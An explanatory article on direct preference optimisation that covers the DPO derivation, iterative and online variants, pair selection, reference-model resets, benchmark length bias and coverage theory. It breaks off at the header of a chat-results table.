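# Iterative preference optimisation and whether it beats offline DPO

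## What does DPO do with a fixed set of preference pairs?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers then used to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. DPO spread quickly, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

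The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that all the pairs exist before training starts. In iterative DPO, a later form, the model writes new responses between rounds of training, a labeller ranks them, and training continues on the new pairs. Both forms usually minimise the same loss function, so the debate over whether the iterative form is better is mostly about data. It therefore helps to know which information in a pair affects the loss.

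### From preferences to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). This makes the model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Preference training normally starts from a policy that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. Training then moves to comparisons, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

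To learn from comparisons one needs some account of where they come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the preferences. The derivation of DPO depends on this fact.

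In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs under this assumption, and then train the policy to pursue the goal

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and beta ($\beta$) sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

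### How the reward drops out

This goal has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses from $\pi$, so it can go inside the same average as the reward, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator need not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution and costs only a constant that the policy cannot affect. What remains is a KL divergence, which reaches zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

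$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with higher reward. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.2, the best policy makes the higher-reward response about 7.4 times as likely as the other at a beta of 0.1, but only about 1.5 times as likely at a beta of 0.5.

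As a recipe for building the policy the formula is of little use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only their difference. It cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and asking that the observed preferences be as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$:

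$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less likely. So DPO fits a reward model, as RLHF does, but the reward model and the policy are the same network. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, these log-ratios can express any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and does not affect preferences.

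### One pair, worked through

DPO computes the loss for each pair from four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. The following example uses a pair partway through training, with invented log-probabilities and beta set to 0.1. The original paper used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
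|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −60 | −58 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −55 | −58 | −3 | −0.3 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was $\log 2$, about 0.69. The policy now gives the two responses the same probability. This still lowers the loss, because the reference model gave the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one.

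At each training step, the gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, both with strength $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$, where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the two implicit rewards. In the example, $\sigma(-0.5)$ is about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.62 if the two implicit rewards were swapped. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get a larger push, while pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

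The chosen response can become less likely despite the push on it, because all responses share the same network parameters and the loss depends only on the gap. If the policy's log-probabilities in the example were both −62, the chosen response would have lost 2 relative to the reference model and the rejected response 7. The gap would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47, even though both responses had become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as one of DPO's core problems, and *From r to Q* (2024), a later paper from Chelsea Finn's group at Stanford, links a decline in implicit rewards during training to the choice of reference model. The probability taken from both responses goes to other responses, which may not appear in any pair.

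For DPO to assign 90% probability to a preference, the implicit rewards of the two responses must differ by about 2.2. When beta is 0.1, the log-probability gap between the responses must therefore grow by 22 relative to the reference model, but when beta is 0.5, it must grow by only 4.4. A low beta thus lets the policy move far from the reference model before a pair stops having much effect on training. The standard loss also treats a slight preference the same as a strong one.

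### Why the method is offline

The DPO loss is calculated the same way whether a person, another model or the policy itself wrote the two responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage because it makes DPO suitable for training on another model's responses. They also point out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee about how much expected reward rises as the loss falls.

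The drawback of a fixed set is that the policy gets no feedback on its current outputs. If training makes a new kind of bad answer more likely, and no pair contains an example of it, no label penalises it. Reinforcement learning works differently, and studies of DPO repeatedly use two of its methods as comparisons.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, which alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several updates on those samples. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability too much at once. In RLHF, a reward model scores each sampled response, and PPO makes responses that score better than expected more likely.

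*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that work) and compares each response's score with the group's average. This average replaces the second network that PPO trains to estimate a response's expected score.

A preference pair is on-policy if both responses come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, including an older version of the same policy. Training is offline if the data are fixed in advance, and online if new data keep arriving during training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, also distinguish the source of the text from whether the dataset is fixed.

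### Two kinds of offline set

A fixed set of pairs can start out on-policy in offline DPO, so the two distinctions are not equivalent. In the first recipe that Rafailov and colleagues give, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model and has people rank them. These once-sampled pairs are on-policy at the first update, when the policy and the reference model are the same, and become a little more out of date with each further update. *DeepSeekMath* describes the same drift for data sampled from the fine-tuned model, which closely resembles fresh samples from the policy early in training but not later.

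The pairs can instead be written by other models, as in most public preference datasets. They are then off-policy from the first update, and may contain better answers than the policy would produce or mistakes it would never make.

The original DPO experiments used both pairs sampled from the researchers' own model and pairs from an outside model. For a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from their own fine-tuned model and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. For dialogue, they used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from an unidentified model. They had no fine-tuned model to match that dataset, so they created a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the text in the pairs.

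Later studies use "offline" or "off-policy" both for pairs sampled from the starting model and for pairs written by other models, so readers have to check which is meant. Lanchantin and colleagues train their offline baseline on responses that the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote before training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compare on-policy pairs with responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' answers. They relabel those responses with the same preference model that ranks the on-policy pairs. Beating the first baseline shows that refreshing the samples helps, but a gain over the second could mean only that a model learns better from its own text, and pairs sampled once from that model would also provide this benefit.

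### How studies score the result

Most of the evidence is reported as win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge, usually another language model, picks the trained model's response over an opponent's. Rafailov and colleagues used a model of about 6 billion parameters, small even in 2023, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 picked its summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time when the model was trained with DPO and 57% when it was trained with PPO.

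AlpacaEval 2 standardises the procedure with 805 instructions, using GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, as both the opponent and the basis of the judge. Its known weakness is that the judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how badly this distorted the scores in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, where GPT-4 Turbo competed against its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

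Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preferences from which model is answering, how hard the instruction is, and the difference in length between the answers. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The same two instructions now gave 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is only partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter model between 23% and 29% just by changing its target length. A lead of a few points between two training methods could therefore come from length alone if one of them produces longer answers.

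Arena-Hard is a tougher set of 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 real user queries in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A judge model rates each answer against a fixed baseline on a five-point scale, twice, with the order swapped. A Bradley-Terry fit then converts the 1,000 judgments into a win rate.

All of these numbers depend on the judge. Before training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further, Lanchantin and colleagues scored it at 27.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with one GPT-4 judge and at 21.3% with GPT-4o. Differences within a study under one judge are therefore much stronger evidence than differences between studies.

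Math problems don't need a judge, because a program can check the final answer against the known one. Lanchantin and colleagues use a checker that accepts 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, and report accuracy on Math500, a standard set of 500 problems, averaged over 50 attempts at each. The program checks only the final answer, so a wrong argument that reaches the right number still counts as correct.

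## How does one round of iterative DPO work?

Iterative DPO repeats a cycle of sampling responses, ranking them and training on them with the DPO loss. Published versions differ at almost every step, so two studies of "iterative DPO" may have tested rather different procedures.

### Origins

Developers were repeatedly collecting new human preferences before DPO existed. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthropic in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 project in 2023 ran RLHF in roughly weekly rounds. Crowdworkers talked to the latest model and compared its responses, and developers used those comparisons to train the next one. The Llama 2 developers began with about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and collected about 1.4 million more over the rounds.

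Two papers brought DPO into this loop in December 2023. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) already had an iterative method for a different loss function, Cringe, and showed in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* that DPO could be iterated the same way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, had it answer 20,000 further prompts, ranked the answers with a reward model, and trained again on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. Xiong and colleagues arrived at the same loop through theory. They proved, for a simplified kind of reward, that a learner doesn't need a starting dataset that already covers the good responses if it can ask for new preferences during training and chooses the questions well.

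### The loop in pseudocode

```
policy    ← starting model
reference ← starting model

for each round:
    take a batch of prompts
    for each prompt:
        sample K responses from the policy
        have the labeller score or rank them
        if all K tie, drop the prompt
        pair the best response (chosen) with the worst (rejected)
    optionally add pairs from earlier rounds
    train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss,
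        measured against the reference
    keep the reference, or replace it with the new policy
```

The policy stays frozen while it generates responses, so all of a round's new pairs come from the same model. Training then usually continues from the previous round's weights. Xu and colleagues instead restarted training from the initial fine-tuned model in every round, so the first round influenced the final model only through the responses it helped produce.

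### Prompts and samples

A developer can use new prompts in each round or return to the same ones. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe splitting the prompts into equal parts and using one part per round, so that the policy always answers questions it has not yet trained on. Lanchantin and colleagues instead reused prompts in their chat experiments. They used only 1,000 user prompts for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so in online training the policy received each prompt about 48 times and wrote new responses each time. Reusing prompts makes it easier to see what fresh responses contribute, because when every round uses new prompts, a later model has also seen more questions, which alone could improve it.

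Xu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt (K = 4), and Xiong and colleagues sampled eight in their larger experiments. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on when to stop sampling, used 16 in its iterative DPO runs. A larger K widens the gap in quality between the best and worst responses, but with diminishing returns. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two responses, 2.1 for four, 2.8 for eight and 3.5 for sixteen. Going from eight to sixteen doubles the compute needed for generation and widens the gap by about a quarter.

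Picking the best of K also keeps the chosen response close to what the policy already does. Xiong and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log K - (K-1)/K$ on the KL divergence between a policy and its best-of-K version, which is only about 1.2 for eight responses. This closeness is also a limitation, because if the policy almost never writes a good answer to some prompt, a few more samples are unlikely to produce one.

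The sampling temperature controls how varied the responses are. At a temperature of 1, which Lanchantin and colleagues used, responses follow the policy's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and at zero all K responses are normally identical, so there is nothing to compare. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic got variety by taking the two responses in a comparison from models saved at different points in training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the temperature.

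Ties matter most when an answer checker labels the responses, since it can only mark them right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all K attempts get the same mark with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but 43% for one it solves nine times in ten. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the maths problems in each batch for this reason. Skipping ties concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty for the current policy, which change as the policy improves. *BEACON* also skips ties, but it scores responses with a reward model, so exact ties should be much rarer.

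### Which responses to pair

Developers usually pair the best response with the worst, which Lanchantin and colleagues justify as simple and stable. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, object that this wastes most of the data. Eight responses contain 28 possible pairs, and the standard recipe keeps one. Training on all of them would take a lot of compute and might be unstable, so Gupta and colleagues split the responses at their average score and changed the loss to favour the whole upper set over the lower one. They report an improvement of up to 17.5% in length-controlled win rate over the best competing method.

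Using more of the responses probably doesn't always help. When Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct maths answer with every incorrect one, the model did about as well as it did with one random pair per problem. That may be because right-or-wrong marks don't measure degrees of quality, so the extra pairs add little.

Researchers also disagree about how different the two responses should be. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) marks seven points on the range of rewards for a prompt, from the minimum to the maximum, which allows 21 kinds of pair, including best against worst. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a split in the literature between methods that maximise the difference in quality and those that use small, precise differences.

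Lan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the two responses in a pair are too close. Both responses correctly work out how long a printer needs for 200 pages, and their rewards are 0.95 and 0.91. Training widened the gap between their log-probabilities, as the DPO loss is designed to do, but both log-probabilities fell. The chosen response went from −14.3 to −121.5 and the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2, so the model became far less likely to write either correct answer.

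Pairing the best response with the worst requires judging all K responses, which is expensive when people do it. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) therefore asked which single pair would be most worth labelling. Their policy, built on Llama 3 8B, wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions. For each possible pair, they computed the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, which needs no label. They then sent the labeller the pair with the smallest gap, the one with the largest gap, or a random one. The PairRM model stood in for human labellers.

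Pairs with the smallest gaps gave the best policy, random pairs came next, and pairs with the largest gaps did worst. More labels didn't always help. In a related test that ranked pairs across the whole dataset, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate.

Their explanation is that a label is most useful where the policy is most uncertain. The policy's implicit rewards agreed with the labeller on 54% to 55% of small-gap pairs, barely better than chance, compared with 61% to 63% of large-gap pairs. This also resolves most of the conflict with the printer example, because Lan and colleagues worry about responses of nearly equal quality, whereas Yang and colleagues select responses with nearly equal implicit rewards under the policy. Such responses can still differ a lot in quality, and then the label corrects a real mistake.

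Selection mattered more over several rounds. With 5,000 labels in each of three rounds, the policy improved for a round or two and then got worse under random selection, but it improved in every round under small-gap selection. Yang and colleagues also tried spreading 30,000 instructions unevenly over the rounds. Putting most of them first gave a win rate of 13.5% when judged by GPT-4, against 13.1% for an even split and 12.1% for putting most of them last. The even split did slightly better when judged by PairRM, so the results support little more than not leaving most of the instructions until the end.

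These gains might not hold with human annotators, who find close pairs harder to judge. Yang and colleagues also counted every label as equally expensive. A newer study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), varied how pairs were chosen for online DPO while keeping the prompts, starting model and labelling budget fixed. It found that random selection was hard to improve on.

### Who ranks the responses

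The loop works with any labeller that can put responses in order, but labellers differ in what they know and how they fail.

| Labeller | What it provides | Where its preferences come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A choice between responses | Their own judgement | Slow, expensive and often in disagreement |
| Reward model | A score for each response | The preference pairs it trained on | Unreliable on responses unlike its training data |
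| Judge model | A comparison or a grade | Another language model's training | Biases such as a liking for long answers |
| The policy itself | A grade for its own responses | What the policy already contains | Can reinforce its own errors |
| Answer checker | Right or wrong | A known correct answer | Works only where answers can be checked |

Most of the other sources of labels are meant to imitate human labels, but human labels are noisy. Xiong and colleagues put agreement between people at only around 70%. Most iterative DPO experiments use a reward model because it is cheaper and more consistent. However, it also repeats its mistakes consistently. The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used for chat gave higher scores to long responses, and the policy's responses grew longer during training. In self-rewarding, introduced in 2024, the policy grades its own responses. This removes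 the need for a separate labeller but can go wrong over successive rounds.

The source of the preferences determines whether a label is new or recycled. A new label adds information about what people want, or about which answer is correct, that the original pairs did not contain. A recycled label comes from a model trained only on those pairs. The model may apply the old preferences well to new responses, but its labels add no information about the preferences themselves. A reward model trained on a large outside collection gives new labels, even if no person takes part in the loop. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, used a reward model that their benchmark supplied for its own human preferences, so their second round relied largely on recycled labels.

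The term "offline" can be misleading here. Xiong and colleagues call training offline whenever it requests no new human preferences. By that definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, even though it samples fresh responses throughout training.

They also compared the two kinds of label on a 3-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, stood in for human labellers, and every method received about 77,000 of its labels. Offline DPO received them all at the start. Iterative DPO began with 25,000 and received the other 52,000 on fresh responses over three rounds. A third method fitted its own reward model to the offline labels and used it to label new responses in several stages, so all of its later labels were recycled.

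On UltraRM's scale, offline DPO scored 2.15, the method with recycled labels 2.59, and iterative DPO with new labels 2.67, so recycling brought most of the improvement. Xiong and colleagues suspect that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, so a reward model may learn more from the same pairs than the policy does. The further gain from new labels is uncertain because UltraRM both supplied the labels and scored the results. When GPT-4 compared each model with offline DPO on 100 prompts from a different dataset, recycled and new labels performed almost equally well. Xiong and colleagues still treat recycled labels as a second choice, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on.

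### What resetting the reference model does

At the end of a round, the developer either keeps the old reference model or replaces it with the new policy. Xiong and colleagues keep the starting model as the reference throughout, whereas a similar recipe from the company Snorkel AI replaces it every round. This choice changes which policy the loop moves toward.

Suppose that each round solves its training problem exactly and that the labeller's preferences always follow the same reward $r$. The formula for the best policy gives, after round one,

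$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\propto$ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If $\pi_1$ becomes the reference, round two multiplies by the same factor again, and after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/T)}.$$

A single round with beta divided by $T$ would give exactly the same policy. For example, ten rounds at a beta of 0.1, with a reset each time, are equivalent to one round at 0.01.

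In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses and beta is 1. Round one multiplies their starting probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each of these by their total, 2.79, gives the new probabilities.

| Response | Reward | Start | After round 1 | After round 2, reference reset | After round 2, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
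| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

With a reset, the average reward rises from 1.35 after round one to 1.76 after round two, while the KL divergence from the starting policy nearly triples, from 0.32 to 0.92. With enough rounds, the policy would give response C almost every time.

With a fixed reference, the policy stops changing after round one. By then C's implicit reward is exactly 1 higher than B's, so the policy predicts that the labeller will prefer C 73% of the time, which matches the labeller's actual rate. The many small pushes towards C and the fewer, larger pushes towards B therefore cancel out.

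Any benefit of further rounds with a fixed reference must therefore come from something the calculation leaves out. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and a finite set of pairs gives only a rough estimate of the reward, which fresh pairs can improve. Many labellers also violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. A reward model that always picks the response with the higher score will pick C over B 100% of the time, which no finite gap in implicit rewards can fit. The policy can then keep changing for as long as training continues, whatever the reference.

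The choice of reference also affects how useful old pairs are. If the estimated reward changes between rounds, resetting the reference adds the estimates together, so the reference model still reflects earlier preferences. With a fixed reference and only new pairs, the exact solution depends only on the latest estimate. Xiong and colleagues keep the reference fixed and, in their larger experiments, train on all the pairs collected so far, which preserves the earlier information but includes off-policy pairs.

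The policy can move in stages without loosening the constraint overall. In their method with recycled labels, Xiong and colleagues start with a high beta and lower it step by step, reaching the intended value only at the last stage. They do this because good responses can be very rare under the starting policy. Suppose the best response beats the average by a reward of 1 and beta is 0.1. Rejection sampling, which draws responses and keeps the better ones more often, would then keep about one in 22,000. Splitting the same change into 11 stages raises the share kept at each stage to about 40%.

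In practice, neither fixing the reference nor updating it is always better. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed for chat, but for maths they updated it along with the response generator. On maths, online training with a fixed reference could collapse into very short answers. The derivation shows that several rounds with resets and one offline run at the same beta are under different constraints, which any comparison between them has to take into account.

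### From offline to online on one scale

Offline, iterative and online DPO differ in how often they update the response generator to match the model being trained. Lanchantin and colleagues measure this with the synchronisation interval, $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the generator. In online DPO, $s$ is 1, so every update uses responses from the latest version of the model, while offline DPO never refreshes the generator, so $s$ is infinite. Iterative DPO covers everything in between, and they call it semi-online when the refreshes are frequent.

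For a method described in rounds, $s$ is the number of pairs per round times the number of passes over them, divided by the batch size. Yang and colleagues made one pass over 5,000 pairs per round in batches of 128, so $s$ is about 39. The pairs in each round are on-policy at the first update and up to 38 updates old at the last.

The scale applies only to responses that the policy itself wrote at some point. Its offline end therefore refers to pairs sampled once from the policy, not to a dataset written by other models. The value of $s$ does not measure how far the policy moves between refreshes, because that also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and beta. Ten updates at a high learning rate can leave the pairs more out of date than a hundred at a low one.

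## Why might pairs sampled from the current model teach more?

Updating the model that generates responses helps only if the new responses carry information that the old ones lacked. The main theoretical argument that they do starts from the premise that good responses can be rare at the beginning of training.

Suppose that the starting policy checks its own arithmetic in one response out of 1,000, and that labellers usually prefer the responses that do. A developer who samples two responses to each of 10,000 prompts gets about 20 with a check. Offline DPO can train on those 20 repeatedly, but it doesn't collect any more. Iterative DPO samples new responses from the updated model, and more of them will contain a check if the first round made checking more common. If each round multiplied the odds of a check by five, the next three batches would contain about 100, 490 and 2,200 examples.

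More examples give a better estimate of how much labellers value the check. The standard error of the measured preference rate is at most about 11 percentage points with 20 comparisons and about 1 with 2,200. All this depends on good responses appearing at least occasionally in the first batch, and on the labeller recognising them.

### Coverage

Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that a good policy would give. Theorists usually measure it with the largest ratio between the two probabilities,

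$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the responses in the data came from and $\pi$ is the policy of interest. A large constant means poor coverage. If the best policy checks its arithmetic in half of its responses and the starting policy does so in one out of 1,000, the ratio is 500. The ratio can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, so a low beta makes the problem worse.

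Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs much better coverage than reinforcement learning does. Their argument uses an example with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and labellers like A and B equally. A policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10% has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the loss depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to B's, and both have fallen by the same proportion. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be large rather than infinite, but the shift to C still wouldn't change the loss.

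DPO is therefore safe in general only under global coverage, where the constant stays bounded for every possible policy. Taken literally, this requirement is impractical for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the global constant is at least that large. But networks generalise between similar responses, and Song and colleagues give a milder version of the condition that allows for this.

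Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by calculating the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. A policy that writes C one time in ten will soon sample it, and the penalty will then lower the policy's reward. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the reference model only has to cover policies within that limit.

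The online method in this theorem is ordinary RLHF that reuses existing preference labels, not iterative DPO. The result therefore supports sampling fresh responses even without collecting new preferences. Song and colleagues tested this idea with HyPO, a hybrid that applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset and a KL penalty to fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 44.4% with DPO and 50.5% with HyPO, and its KL divergence was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 26.0% and reached 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. HyPO still scored below PPO on summaries, so controlling the KL divergence doesn't explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage.

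### How coverage can improve from round to round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse iterative DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They track how coverage changes as the policy that generates the responses changes, whereas earlier theory mostly treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model.

Their policies multiply the starting policy's probabilities by $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of numerical features of a response and $\theta$ is the list of weights to learn. The best policy has weights $\theta^*$. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the best policy with how much they vary under the policy that generated the data. If a feature hardly varies in the data, the pairs give little information about its weight.

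Each round of DPO fits new weights to only the latest batch of pairs and always uses the starting policy as the reference. If the batch is large enough, the new weights are closer to $\theta^*$ than the old ones. The worst-case coverage constant is better for policies this close to $\theta^*$, so the next batch is more informative and brings the weights closer still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

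A simplified calculation illustrates the speed. In their bound, the squared distance from $\theta^*$ after a round is proportional to $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The table sets the other factors to one and uses their crudest estimate of coverage, $C = e^{2r}$ for a policy at distance $r$. The starting policy is at distance 3, and each round has 500 pairs.

| Round | Coverage constant of the sampling policy | Distance after the round | Distance offline, same total pairs |
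|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The first round is no better than offline training, since the starting policy generated both sets of pairs. Almost all of the benefit comes in the second round. In this calculation, offline DPO would need about 160,000 pairs to get as close as iterative DPO gets with 1,500.

Kim and colleagues prove a general lower bound for offline learning. For some starting policies and preferences, any learner that relies on a fixed set of pairs sampled from the starting policy needs at least on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs to reach distance $\epsilon$. This holds for any method of learning from the set, including DPO. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage constant replaces $C$.

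For on-policy DPO, the coverage constant is multiplied only by about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, the number of rounds needed. At an error of 0.1, this factor is 2.3 instead of 100, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 instead of 10,000.

These factors overstate the total saving, because on-policy training also needs enough pairs to average out the noise in the labels. That number doesn't depend on coverage and is on the order of $R^2/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ is the greatest distance at which $\theta^*$ may lie. The total is the larger of this number and the one that depends on coverage. If $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, then leaving out constants and using the exact logarithm, $\ln(R/\epsilon)$, on-policy DPO needs about 39,000 pairs to reach an error of 0.1, and offline DPO needs a million. For an error of 0.01, they need 250,000 and 100 million, and the on-policy total is then set by label noise rather than coverage.

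Coverage is worst in the first round and precision matters most in the last, so Kim and colleagues show that, under a somewhat stronger assumption about how coverage changes with distance, a developer can start with a large batch, shrink the next ones, and finish with another large one. With this schedule, the number of rounds no longer grows as the target error gets smaller.

They also propose a sampling method that needs only two rounds. Half of the pairs in each round come from the current policy, and the other half from a fixed distribution that the developer calculates before training. This distribution, adapted from the theory of experimental design, spreads the samples so that no response's reward remains very uncertain. The first round then yields a policy with good coverage, and the second refines it. Whatever the starting policy's coverage, the number of pairs needed grows as $dR^2/\epsilon^2$,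 where $d$ is the number of features. However, calculating the fixed distribution involves every possible response to every prompt, so the method isn't feasible for a language model in its current form. The summarisation and chat experiments don't use this sampler.

### What the experiments add

Those experiments compare ordinary on-policy and offline DPO. For summarisation, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for five rounds, using a larger reward model to label the pairs. The offline run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five repetitions, on-policy training kept improving, while offline training levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. Since the offline pairs were also sampled from the starting model, the difference can't come from training on text from another source.

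For chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the labeller. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
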